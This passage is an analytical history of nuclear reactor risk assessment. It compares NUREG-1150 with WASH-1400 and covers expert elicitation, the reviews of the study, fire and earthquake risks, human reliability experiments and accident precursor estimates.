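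The experts had one to four months to work on their answers, and could run calculations or look for more data. At a final meeting they explained their methods to each other but did not discuss their probabilities, because people in groups tend to move towards agreement. Two members of the project staff, one who knew the technical subject and one who knew how to elicit probabilities, then interviewed the experts, nearly always one at a time. The staff turned the answers into distributions, gave every expert equal weight in the combined result, and sent each one a write-up to check.

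### Would the molten core melt through the wall?

At Peach Bottom, the most disputed containment question was whether the molten core, after breaking out of the reactor vessel, would spread across the floor, reach the steel wall of the containment building and melt through it. A hole there would give radioactive material a way out early in the accident. Nobody could run a full-scale test, so NUREG-1150 put the question to a panel of six: two from national laboratories, two from universities, one from an engineering firm and one from EPRI.

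Some members of the panel thought early failure was likely and others thought it unlikely, so the combined distribution had two peaks with little between them. Taylor (1991), in *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, sent the commissioners the reviewers' comments on this and many other questions, along with the NRC staff's replies.

When experts split like this, replacing one of them can change the result considerably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three experts put the probability of melt-through at 0.9 and three put it at 0.1. With equal weights, about 100 of the 200 samples for Peach Bottom would use 0.9 and the rest would use 0.1. The mean would be 0.5, a value that none of the six believes. If someone who agreed with the high group replaced one expert in the low group, the mean would rise to 0.63 and the median would be 0.9. The opposite replacement would lower the mean to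 0.37, and the median would be 0.1.

The NRC's special review committee saw the same problem in the real result, which it said "depends critically on the composition of the expert panel." The committee asked for a better answer because the uncertainty was very large and the consequences severe. The NRC agreed and pointed to its continuing research.

The safeguards committee added that a different group of experts had answered the question for the 1987 draft and had predicted a high probability of early failure. The committee had seen no major change in the evidence between the two drafts. The NRC replied that by 1989 it had more information on several important questions, but its example was a different question, the heating of the building's air by a spray of molten core. So the answer on the steel wall may have changed mainly because different experts gave it. Even so, a two-humped distribution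 is better than a single best estimate because it shows that the experts disagreed.

### The first draft and its critics

The elicitation described above was the NRC's second attempt. The 1987 draft received 55 sets of comments, totalling about 800 pages, and three organised reviews. Herbert Kouts, who had also served on the Lewis Committee, led a panel that reviewed the method for estimating uncertainty and reported in December 1987. William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, led a broader review for the NRC, published in May 1988. The American Nuclear Society set up a committee, which issued its first report in April 1988.

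All three reviews of the draft found defects in the method. Critics strongly objected to how the NRC had obtained expert opinions. Many readers could not follow the draft, partly because of how it displayed the results, and the Lewis Committee had also found WASH-1400 hard to follow.

For the second draft of NUREG-1150, the NRC designed the more formal elicitation and rebuilt much of the analysis. It showed the results as full distributions with their means and medians marked, and extended the work to fires and earthquakes at Surry and Peach Bottom. The American Nuclear Society's committee called the second draft "essentially a new study" and considered the first obsolete. The NRC agreed and recommended that people stop using the first draft's results.

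Comments on the draft of WASH-1400 were more than twice as long as those on the 1987 draft of NUREG-1150, yet the estimated probability of a core melt hardly changed in the final version of WASH-1400. The 1987 review seems to have had more effect because the NRC had set up organised panels whose conclusions it could not easily overlook, and because it was willing to spend two more years on the work, rather than because of the volume of comments.

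### The second round of reviews

In June 1989 the NRC appointed a special committee of nine, again chaired by Kouts, to review the second draft. Its members included Kastenberg and the director of WASH-1400, Rasmussen. Three members came from Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Leo LeSage of Argonne National Laboratory served on this committee while chairing the American Nuclear Society's. Loewenstein, another former member of the Lewis Committee, belonged to the society's committee until June 1989. Reviewers were evidently still scarce, since the same few people were doing much of the work.

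The special committee questioned the analysts at length and studied their methods. But in the report that Taylor passed on, it said it had not been able to repeat the analyses or assess whether the results were complete or correct. Its approval therefore applies much more to the methods than to the results.

The special committee called NUREG-1150 "a good report", and the American Nuclear Society's committee called it "a major achievement". The safeguards committee had no serious disagreement with either committee, but it was disappointed that the NRC's staff would draw almost no general conclusions from a study that had taken nearly five years and cost $17 million. All three committees recommended publishing it without major new analysis.

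The NRC followed this advice, so most of the remaining criticisms led to changes in wording, extra explanation or promises of research. It collected its replies in a third volume, *Severe Accident Risks* (1991), with one appendix for each draft.

### Objections to expert opinion

The special committee preferred the formal elicitation to the usual practice, in which analysts make judgements informally and often fail to record them. It still considered expert opinion less satisfying than experiments or well-tested models, and doubted that another set of experts would reproduce the results. The safeguards committee wrote that "with insufficient information there can be no experts" on the behaviour of a molten core.

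The NRC replied that running a computer model does not remove the need for judgement, because someone has to choose the model, set its inputs and decide whether a calculation for one accident applies to similar ones. This is a good answer to the idea that models could replace experts, but it does not address the doubt about reproducibility, which the NRC accepted and proposed to study.

Both committees thought the panels had too many analysts and too few people who had done experiments or practical engineering. The NRC said it had looked for specialists from outside reactor safety but had little time to teach them the subject. Of the two it recruited, one withdrew because he was uncomfortable applying his knowledge to reactor accidents, and the other studied the subject and proved valuable.

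The safeguards committee also disliked choosing experts to represent a spread of opinions, and would have chosen them mainly for their knowledge. The health specialists behind WASH-1400 gave too narrow a range, which supports the NRC's approach. But if experts chosen for their range of opinions all count equally, a poorly supported view gets as much weight as a well-supported one. The NRC defended equal weights by saying they had performed best in many studies.

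Another concern was who paid the experts. The safeguards committee had heard that the project paid for only about 20 per cent of them and that the rest came from the NRC or its contractors, an arrangement that favoured people whose organisations depended on the agency. The NRC corrected the figures, saying that the project had paid for about 30 per cent, other NRC projects for 45 per cent and the nuclear industry for 25 per cent. The correction hardly weakens the objection, because the NRC or the industry it regulates paid for all the experts.

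Some objections concerned how the experts' answers were handled afterwards. In several cases the question changed after the interviews, and Sandia's staff adjusted the answers to fit. The special committee wrote that the panels had not reviewed these changes, while the NRC said that its staff had discussed them with the experts in "virtually all cases". The committee also said that only one of three experts had given a distribution for whether a hot coolant pipe would burst before the core broke through the vessel, while the NRC said that two had. The committee could not tell how the staff had combined the three answers and would not judge the result.

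In other cases, reviewers thought the NRC should have calculated an answer instead of asking experts for one. For example, the experts had estimated that cooling equipment would fail 70 to 80 per cent of the time if the surrounding air became hotter than the equipment was designed for. The special committee wanted an analysis of how hot the equipment itself would get. The NRC replied that it had given the experts data on what the equipment could tolerate and the temperatures at which lubricants break down, but it did not say that anyone had done the calculation.

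### Very small numbers and missing accidents

The special committee advised caution with any core damage frequency much below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, because errors in the treatment of human behaviour and external events could easily be larger than that. It thought risks to an individual below about 10⁻⁷ a year could be ignored. The NRC basically agreed. The final version still contains graphs that run down to 10⁻⁹ per reactor-year, but with a warning under them about values at or below 10⁻⁷, which could change if events that nobody studied were included.

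The committee also accepted the practice of dropping accident sequences with frequencies below about a hundredth of the total core damage frequency. For a plant with a total of 10⁻⁵, the cutoff would be 10⁻⁷. Experience suggested that this made no noticeable difference, but the practice is safe only if few sequences lie just under the cutoff, since a hundred of them would double the total. The committee questioned the omission of reactor vessel rupture, whose frequency the analysts had put between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. At the upper end, it would add a tenth to a total of 10⁻⁵. The NRC replied that its contribution was negligible.

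The reviewers named several other things that the analysts had not covered:

- **Errors of commission**, in which operators do something harmful instead of failing to do something useful. The NRC said that methods for estimating these were not ready when the work began in 1985.
- **Accidents during shutdown or at low power.** The NRC conceded that recent studies suggested these might be significant, and had begun to analyse them for Surry and Grand Gulf.
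- **Sabotage.** The NRC thought that the threat changed too much over time for an estimate to be meaningful.
- **The quality of a plant's management**, which no risk assessment had yet included.
- **Fires and earthquakes at the other three plants.** The NRC blamed limits on time and money.

The most striking omission is errors of commission, in which operators take an action that makes an accident worse. The operators at Three Mile Island had made such an error, but more than a decade later the NRC's main risk study still left these errors out.

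The treatment of human error had another weakness. For accidents in which a boiling-water reactor fails to shut down, different analysts used different methods to estimate operator error at Grand Gulf and Peach Bottom. The special committee could not tell how much of the difference between the two estimates came from the methods and the analysts. The NRC pointed to differences between the plants, such as where the emergency system injects boron to stop the chain reaction, which affects how much the operators have to do. But it acknowledged that it could not easily estimate how much the choice of method and analyst had affected the estimates.

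## Did the new numbers confirm the old ones?

Surry and Peach Bottom are the only plants that both WASH-1400 and NUREG-1150 analysed in detail. NUREG-1150's median estimate of how often internal causes would damage the core was half of WASH-1400's for Surry and one-fourteenth of it for Peach Bottom. Internal causes here are equipment failures, operator errors and the loss of power from the grid.

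| Plant | Study | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | WASH-1400 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶* | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵* | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴* |
| Surry | NUREG-1150 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Peach Bottom | WASH-1400 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶* | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵* | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴* |
| Peach Bottom | NUREG-1150 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

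These frequencies are per reactor-year. They come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, except for those with an asterisk, which are calculated from each plant's median using WASH-1400's general error factor of 5 and assuming a log-normal distribution.

The 1975 figures are for core melt, and the 1990 figures are for core damage, a broader category. A 1990 figure for core melt alone would be somewhat lower, so the true fall is probably larger than the table shows.

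The 1975 medians may also be too low. The NRC calls them point estimates, and if the WASH-1400 team got them by adding the medians of separate accident sequences, they have the fault that Lewis described in 1985. NUREG-1150 shows how large this error can be. The medians for Surry's seven classes of internal accident add up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about a third less than the median of the total. At Peach Bottom, the sum is about 40 per cent too low.

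### Safer plants and better methods

The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that interprets the results, attributes the lower frequencies to changes at the plants and to better analysis.

At Surry, accidents in which the reactor loses cooling water through a leak or a broken pipe made up most of the 1975 figure. In 1990, about two-thirds of the mean came from station blackouts, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power. The analysts had raised their estimate of the frequency of small leaks tenfold, because experience had shown that reactor coolant pump seals can fail. But the owner had since connected several emergency systems at Surry's two reactors, so each could use the other's pumps and water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that these connections cut the core damage frequency from internal causes by about a factor of three.

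This makes the similar medians at Surry look partly coincidental. Without the connections, the 1990 median would have been about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.5 times the 1975 figure. This estimate is rough because the owner made other changes too, but it suggests that the new analysis found more risk in the original design than WASH-1400 had.

In the 1975 study, the leading accidents at Peach Bottom were failures to shut down and the slow loss of cooling after a shutdown. By 1990 the operators could release steam from the containment building through a steel pipe, which made the slow accidents much less important. The plant had also improved its defences against failed shutdowns, and newer simulations indicated that the operators would have more time to deal with them. The backup diesel generators failed about a tenth as often as those at an average plant, which the NRC credited to good maintenance. The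 NRC did not calculate how much of the 14-fold fall came from changes at the plant rather than changes in the analysis, so the size of the fall is not a measure of the error in the 1975 figure for the plant as it stood then.

The new analysis found specific errors in WASH-1400, some of which overstated the risk and some of which understated it. In WASH-1400, one of the three accidents that contributed most to the risk at Surry began with a broken instrument line under the reactor vessel. WASH-1400 assumed that if one set of spray pumps failed, a second set would run dry and break down. More detailed calculations showed that condensed steam would supply the second set with enough water, so the NRC no longer expected this accident to melt the core.

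The WASH-1400 team had also not recognised the danger from the pump seals, or that a broken steam generator tube could be an important cause of severe accidents. The Lewis Committee had pointed to cracked steam generator tubes at Surry in 1978. NUREG-1150 covered accidents that begin with the rupture of one tube, but not of several at once.

### Fires and earthquakes

The Lewis Committee doubted that fires and earthquakes add as little to the risk as the WASH-1400 team thought, and NUREG-1150 largely confirms those doubts. The table gives the earthquake results separately for the Livermore and EPRI hazard curves, which are two sets of estimates of how often the ground shakes at each strength.

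| Plant and cause | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Mean divided by internal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, fire | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 |
| Surry, earthquake (Livermore) | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| Surry, earthquake (EPRI) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 |
| Peach Bottom, fire | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 |
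| Peach Bottom, earthquake (Livermore) | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 17 |
| Peach Bottom, earthquake (EPRI) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 |

NUREG-1150 estimates that fires alone would damage the core at Peach Bottom more than four times as often as all internal causes combined. At Surry, the mean core damage frequency from fires and earthquakes together is nearly the same as that from internal causes when the EPRI seismic hazard curves are used, and more than three times as high with the Livermore curves.

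Choosing between the Livermore and EPRI curves changes the mean for earthquakes by a factor of about 5 at Surry and 25 at Peach Bottom. The analysts used the same plant model and failure rates each time, so the curves account for the entire difference. The Livermore team allowed for a wide range of views about how shaking weakens with distance, but divided the country into fairly coarse earthquake zones. The EPRI team drew much finer zones and allowed for very little uncertainty about how shaking weakens. The NRC acknowledged that geologists and seismologists had no model they all agreed on.

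Earthquakes look less important when medians are used instead of means. At Surry, the Livermore median is below the median for internal causes, and the Livermore mean is eight times its median because a few very high estimates raise it. The NRC warned that such a mean is "not very representative of the distribution as a whole", and said the gap between the two sets of results at Surry meant little because both ranges were so wide. This is a fair description of one plant, but the mean is still the right figure for the expected number of accidents across many plants.

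Adding fires and earthquakes to the internal causes shrinks or eliminates the drop since 1975. At Surry, the means for all three add up to 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ with the EPRI curves and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ with the Livermore curves, compared with the mean of 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ implied by WASH-1400. At Peach Bottom, the new totals are 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. With the Livermore curves, both plants' totals are more than twice what WASH-1400 implied, even after 15 years of safety improvements.

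The fire results came from weaknesses in the two buildings. In Surry's emergency switchgear room, the cables for two supposedly redundant power supplies ran one above the other, about eight inches apart. A fire there could cut off cooling to the pump seals, causing a leak, and also disable the pumps needed to replace the lost water. At Peach Bottom, the openings where cables left the switchgear were poorly sealed, so a fire could spread to the cables above. More than a decade after the Browns Ferry fire, both plants had weaknesses like the ones there, even though the analysts had given them credit for following the NRC's newer fire protection rules.

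Earthquakes mostly threaten the power supply. At Surry, the leading sequence begins when ceramic insulators in the electrical switchyard break, which cuts the plant off from the grid. Nearly every earlier study of earthquake risk at a nuclear plant had found the same weakness. The shaking can then disable the diesel generators or the equipment that distributes their power.

### Containment, releases and deaths

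The two studies differ most on what happens after the core melts. The executive summary of WASH-1400 said that after a core melt "the containment would ultimately fail" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission). For Surry, NUREG-1150 gave an 81 per cent chance that the containment building would not fail after core damage from internal causes. It put the chance of early failure at about 1 per cent and of late failure at 6 per cent. In the remaining 12 per cent of cases, radioactive material would bypass the building through pipes or steam generator tubes. The building was designed for a pressure of 45 pounds per square inch, but the analysts expected it to withstand about 126.

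Peach Bottom's containment did much worse. The average chance of early failure was 56 per cent, mostly because the molten core might melt through the steel wall, which the experts had disagreed about. Without that mechanism, the figure would have been 20 per cent. In 1975, WASH-1400 treated early failure as certain when the reactor failed to shut down. In 1990, NUREG-1150 still rated it quite likely, though for different reasons.

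Peach Bottom's mean core damage frequency from internal causes is about a ninth of Surry's, but its weaker containment building offsets most of that advantage. Multiplying each plant's mean by the chance that the building fails early or is bypassed gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year at Peach Bottom, about half of Surry's 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Most of the risk to the public at Surry came from accidents that bypass the containment building. The draft of WASH-1400 had put the frequency of one of these, the two-valve accident, at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, which the AEC's staff thought too high. NUREG-1150's median estimate was 4.9 × 10⁻⁸, about 80 times lower, but its mean was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, only 2.5 times lower, because the range ran from 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. Fifteen years of research had lowered the central estimate, which appears to support the staff's view, but had not ruled out a value close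 to the old one.

The estimated releases also changed. For early failures of the containment building, WASH-1400's estimates were typically near the top of the new ranges. For late failures at Surry, the new estimates were somewhat higher, partly because the earlier team had not considered that iodine could escape late in an accident. Releases that bypass the building could still be as large as the largest in WASH-1400. The NRC added that many of the largest uncertainties it now recognised had been "completely unknown" to the WASH-1400 team.

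The NRC compared the two studies' curves for the harm from accidents of a given frequency. On WASH-1400's median curves, an accident causing at least 5,000 cancer deaths happens about once in a million reactor-years. At the same frequency, the NUREG-1150 medians for accidents with internal causes were 400 cancer deaths at Surry and 200 at Peach Bottom. But the median for fires at Peach Bottom was 3,000, so most of the apparent improvement there depends on leaving fires out.

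Estimates of early deaths fell even more. At a frequency of once in ten million reactor-years, WASH-1400 gave 200 early deaths for pressurised-water reactors, while NUREG-1150 gave a median of zero for Surry. The NRC cautioned that the figures are not strictly comparable, because WASH-1400 averaged 68 sites and used different models of health effects. Part of the fall also comes from NUREG-1150's more optimistic assumption about evacuation.

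NUREG-1150 also compared its results with safety goals the NRC had set in 1986. The goals limit the average yearly risk to people near a plant to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for early death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for death from cancer. For accidents with internal causes, the estimates at Surry and Peach Bottom were below both limits. They were about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for early death and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for death from cancer at Surry, and about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ at Peach Bottom.

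All four of these estimates are below 10⁻⁷, and the NRC advised caution with estimates that low. The conclusion that the plants meet the goals is more reliable than the estimates, because even a risk of 10⁻⁷ would be within both goals.

The comparison also left out the harm from reactor accidents caused by earthquakes. With the Livermore curves, these accidents make up about 70 per cent of the mean core damage frequency at Surry. They are also more likely than accidents with internal causes to breach the containment building early, with a probability of about 8 per cent. If each early failure or bypass did the same harm as one from internal causes, including earthquakes would roughly triple Surry's risk of early death but leave it at about one-eighth of the goal. But evacuation would probably be harder after a large earthquake, so the real margin is likely to be smaller.

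### From two plants to a hundred

WASH-1400 extended its results from two plants to about a hundred, and its medians for those two plants differed by less than a factor of two. In NUREG-1150, the medians for the same two plants differ by a factor of 12, and the other three plants in the study widen the spread.

Pressurised-water reactors of the same general type differed most clearly in their estimates for accidents in which the reactor loses its cooling water. The mean was about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year at Surry, 4 × 10⁻⁵ at Sequoyah and 3 × 10⁻⁴ at Zion. At Zion, the water that cooled the pump seals and the emergency pumps flowed through one shared pipe, so a failure there could cause a leak and also disable the pumps meant to replace the lost water. At Sequoyah, even a small leak could set off sprays that quickly emptied the emergency water tank, and the operators then had to switch to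 another supply by hand while under stress.

The two boiling-water plants had much lower frequencies from internal causes, but the NRC warned against assuming the same of other plants of that type. Grand Gulf had an extra diesel generator of a different design, and Peach Bottom's generators were unusually reliable. Such details of the power and cooling systems vary from plant to plant and mattered more than the type of reactor.

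This makes it risky to extend results from two plants to a whole industry. The mean core damage frequencies for Surry and Peach Bottom average 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. If nine plants in ten matched that average and one in ten resembled Zion, the Zion-like plants would account for about 60 per cent of all core damage, and an analyst who studied only Surry and Peach Bottom would miss this. By the time the final version came out, Zion's owner had already changed its procedures to address the problem the study had found, and the NRC recalculated the plant's frequency to account for the changes.

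Five plants are also too few to represent a hundred. The NRC chose them to cover the main types of containment building, so they are a poor sample of power and cooling systems.

### How independent was NUREG-1150?

Rasmussen, who had directed WASH-1400, took the overlap between the two studies' ranges to mean that they agreed. The NRC also wrote of "considerable overlap", but concluded that both plants had probably become safer.

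Overlap is a weak test of agreement, because two ranges with an error factor of 5 overlap until their medians are 25 times apart. At Surry, the medians are close and each lies well inside the other study's range. At Peach Bottom, the ranges overlap only from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The 1990 median is below the 1975 range, and the 1975 median is twice the top of the 1990 range.

If the plants had become much safer between 1975 and 1990, correct estimates for the two years should differ, and similar numbers would be a reason to doubt at least one of them. A fair test of WASH-1400 would apply the 1990 methods to the plants as they stood in 1975. NUREG-1150 did not do this.

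NUREG-1150's analysts derived the risk estimates again by going back to the plants and building new models, but the study was only partly independent of WASH-1400. The NRC published both studies, which relied on event trees and fault trees and shared some data. *Results of core damage frequency analysis for the reference plants* describes the work on Zion as a "limited reanalysis". Rasmussen was also one of the new study's reviewers.

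Roles overlapped inside the project too. Joseph Murphy of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one of its three managers, also sat on an expert panel that helped estimate accident frequencies. The NRC lists four people who served on both the expert panels and the teams that checked the quality of the analysis. People who know a calculation well are useful checkers, but they are less likely to question assumptions they supplied themselves.

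These ties do not seem to have pushed the results towards WASH-1400. The NRC published fire and earthquake frequencies that contradicted the earlier study's conclusions, along with a high frequency for Zion. The overlap between the two studies matters more for risks that both missed, such as sabotage. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) add that NUREG-1150 left out stored spent fuel and accidents that affect several reactors at once. Leaving out multi-reactor accidents is a problem for Surry's low estimate, which relies heavily on help from the neighbouring reactor.

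The earthquake estimates are the best indication of what more independence might have changed. They were the only part of the study in which the analysts ran two separately developed sets of inputs through the same plant model, and the means differed by factors of 5 and 25. Nobody knows how much a second team's fault trees or estimates of human error would have changed the other results.

### Were the 1975 ranges too narrow?

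For internal causes, the 1990 ranges are about as wide as those in WASH-1400, even though the Lewis Committee had called the WASH-1400 range greatly understated. The error factor, which is the square root of the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th, is 4.4 at Surry and 6.1 at Peach Bottom, compared with 5 in WASH-1400.

This does not show that the committee was wrong, because its main complaints were about the inputs, and the 1990 ranges for single classes of accident are often very wide. The error factor is about 15 for failed shutdowns at Peach Bottom and about 370 for the valve accident at Surry. The range for the total frequency is narrower because errors in different classes partly cancel out and some of the most uncertain classes contribute little.

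The estimates for the causes that WASH-1400 had dismissed are also much more uncertain. For fires, the error factor is about 8 at both plants. For earthquakes, it ranges from 18 with the EPRI curves at Surry to 71 with the Livermore curves at Peach Bottom.

WASH-1400 also applied its range of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to reactors in general, for which it was clearly too narrow. The 1990 medians for Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf are both below it, though changes at the plants explain part of the gap. Zion's mean is above it. A range that just covers the means for Peach Bottom and Zion needs an error factor of about 8. If plants typically vary by that much, and the estimate for each plant has an error factor of 5, the combined factor is about 14. This figure is rough because it comes from the two ends of a group of five plants and covers only internal causes.

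The new ranges can mislead in the same way as the old one. At Peach Bottom, the range for core damage frequency from internal causes has a top of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The median for fires alone is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the frequency from all causes is probably above the top of that range. An analyst who looked only at internal causes would have been 95 per cent confident that it was below. NUREG-1150 also covers other causes for Surry and Peach Bottom, but for Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion it gives only the ranges for internal causes, so readers cannot make the same comparison.

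## How do such estimates fare against rival teams and real accidents?

WASH-1400 and NUREG-1150 covered Surry and Peach Bottom fifteen years apart, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between their estimates came from the plants, the methods or the analysts. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre removed the first of these complications by giving several teams the same problem at the same time. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reports that the Centre ran four such exercises, on systems reliability, common-cause failures, human reliability and the modelling of accident sequences.

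The common-cause exercise used the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, which supplies water to the steam generators when the main pumps stop. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* reports that ten teams worked on it. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, counted fifteen teams from eleven countries in the human reliability exercise. The Centre wanted to measure the uncertainties and eventually agree on common procedures.

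Competent teams can disagree about a fixed system because they have to decide where it ends, how to model it and which data to use. Take two backup pumps that each fail one time in 100, with invented numbers:

- A team that treats the pumps as independent gets 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the loss of both.
- A team that uses a beta factor of 0.02 (2 per cent of failures disable both pumps) gets 3 × 10⁻⁴.
- A team that takes its beta factor from other data, and uses 0.1, gets 1.1 × 10⁻³.
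- If that team also counts a shared inlet valve as part of the system, and the valve fails twice in 1,000 demands, it gets 3.1 × 10⁻³.

The highest answer is 31 times the lowest, although nobody has made a mistake in arithmetic.

### Predictions against real crews

Comparing teams with each other cannot show which of them is right. A later project in human reliability analysis (HRA) compared teams' predictions with what reactor operators actually did. Fourteen licensed crews responded to emergencies on a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway, and thirteen teams predicted how often the crews would fail. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarises the results. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance did not see the predictions.

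The predictions varied widely, although the organisers had defined each task in detail. In the scenarios that began with a broken steam generator tube, predictions for a single task could differ by up to a factor of 100 even after the organisers dropped the highest and lowest. Such a spread can change the final result by the same factor. If an accident requires an event that happens once in 100 years, an equipment failure with a probability of 0.01 and a human error, its frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year with an error probability of 0.1 and 10⁻⁷ with 0.001.

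No team was consistently high or low, so a simple correction factor would not have fixed the predictions. The NRC noted that regulators often assume a particular method gives cautious results, but the study did not support this assumption. Many teams also underestimated the hardest tasks. The table shows some predictions by one team from a Mexican university.

| Task | Crews that failed | Predicted probability of failure |
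|---|---|---|
| Hardest task in the tube-rupture scenarios | All | 0.025 |
| Lower the reactor pressure quickly, complex version | 2 of 14 | 0.025 |
| Lower the reactor pressure quickly, basic version | 1 of 14 | 0.004 |
| Start emergency cooling before core damage, after missing an earlier deadline | 0 of 7 | 0.312 |

The team had assumed that operators following written procedures had already worked out what was wrong, but the crews had to keep interpreting the situation as they went. The team changed its approach after seeing these results, and its predictions for the second set of scenarios were better.

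The last row of the table comes from that second set, in which the steam generators lost their water supply. In the complex version, two of the three water-level readings were wrong, and seven of ten crews started a last-resort method of cooling late, though all seven did so before the core would have been damaged. Most teams had used a standard model in which one failure makes the next more likely. Their predictions were too pessimistic and did not allow enough for the new information that reaches a crew as an accident develops. The Lewis Committee had suspected in 1978 that analysts underrated operators in some ways and overrated them in others, and this experiment showed both errors.

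The study could not cleanly separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it. Organisations from five countries took part in a follow-up at an American plant's simulator, which was meant to address such limitations. Liao, Forester and colleagues write in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (2014) that it aimed to confirm and expand the earlier findings. The NRC reported significant agreement between the two studies on the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

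Simulators can test only fairly large probabilities of failure. If none of 14 crews fails, the 90 per cent range for that probability still runs from 10⁻⁴ to 0.13, so predictions that differ by a factor of hundreds would all fit the result.

### Counting near misses

The Lewis Committee had recommended that the NRC analyse operating incidents with the methods of WASH-1400. Oak Ridge National Laboratory started this work in June 1979. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors, events that could be part of a chain leading to severe core damage. For each one they estimated the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They classed 52 as significant, with probabilities of roughly one in 1,000 or more.

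These probabilities can be added up and divided by the 432 reactor-years in the period to estimate how often cores are damaged.

| Event | Estimated probability of severe core damage |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 |
| Loss of instruments at Rancho Seco, California, 1978 | 0.25 |
| The other 49 significant events together | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.94 |

The result is 1.94 ÷ 432, or 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Minarick and Kukielka gave a range of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³, about 20 to 55 times the mean implied by WASH-1400. Three Mile Island makes up half of the total. The preface to their report warned that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

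The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, assembled a review team from its staff, EPRI, the electricity companies and private consultants. In September 1982 it concluded that the Oak Ridge estimate was 30 times too high, which would put the corrected figure between 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo by the NRC's head of research, lists INPO's reasons. INPO thought the Oak Ridge study had given operators too little credit for improvising, used event trees that did not match the real equipment, and counted some irrelevant failures.

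The two sides judged the Browns Ferry fire very differently. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) gives the probabilities each used.

| Failure during the fire | Oak Ridge study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| No high-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Operators cannot lower the reactor pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| No low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The core is damaged if the first failure occurs together with either of the others. These figures alone give a probability of about 0.33 for the Oak Ridge study and 0.0035 for INPO, close to the published values of 0.39 and less than 0.0036. The two sides broadly agreed on what the fire had destroyed but disagreed about what the operators could have repaired or worked around. INPO's figure is almost the same as the one in 300 that the WASH-1400 team had calculated by a method the Lewis Committee rejected.

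INPO re-rated 47 of the significant events besides Three Mile Island and gave a lower probability for all but one. Its typical figure was about a twentieth of the original. But this explains little of the thirtyfold reduction. INPO's probabilities for the 47 events add up to about 0.03, so if Three Mile Island still counts as 1, the total is 1.03 and the frequency is 2.4 × 10⁻³, about half the original. Most of the reduction must have come from INPO's other changes. It gave credit for repairs made since the accidents, and it added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years. Leaving out the newer precursors is hard to defend. The credit for repairs is reasonable in a forecast, but it makes INPO's figure an estimate for improved plants, while Minarick and Kukielka estimated the risk of the plants as they had been.

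### What the precursor study counted twice, and what it missed

The NRC's *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983) records a better objection from the agency's own staff, that giving Three Mile Island a weight of 1 biased the estimate upwards. Suppose a valve sticks open 100 times, each time with a 1 per cent chance of leading to core damage. The expected number of damaged cores is one. If one incident damages a core and counts as 1, while the other 99 still count as 0.01 each, the total is 1.99. An analyst can count accidents or add up the probabilities of near misses, but doing both for the same kind of event nearly doubles the estimate here.

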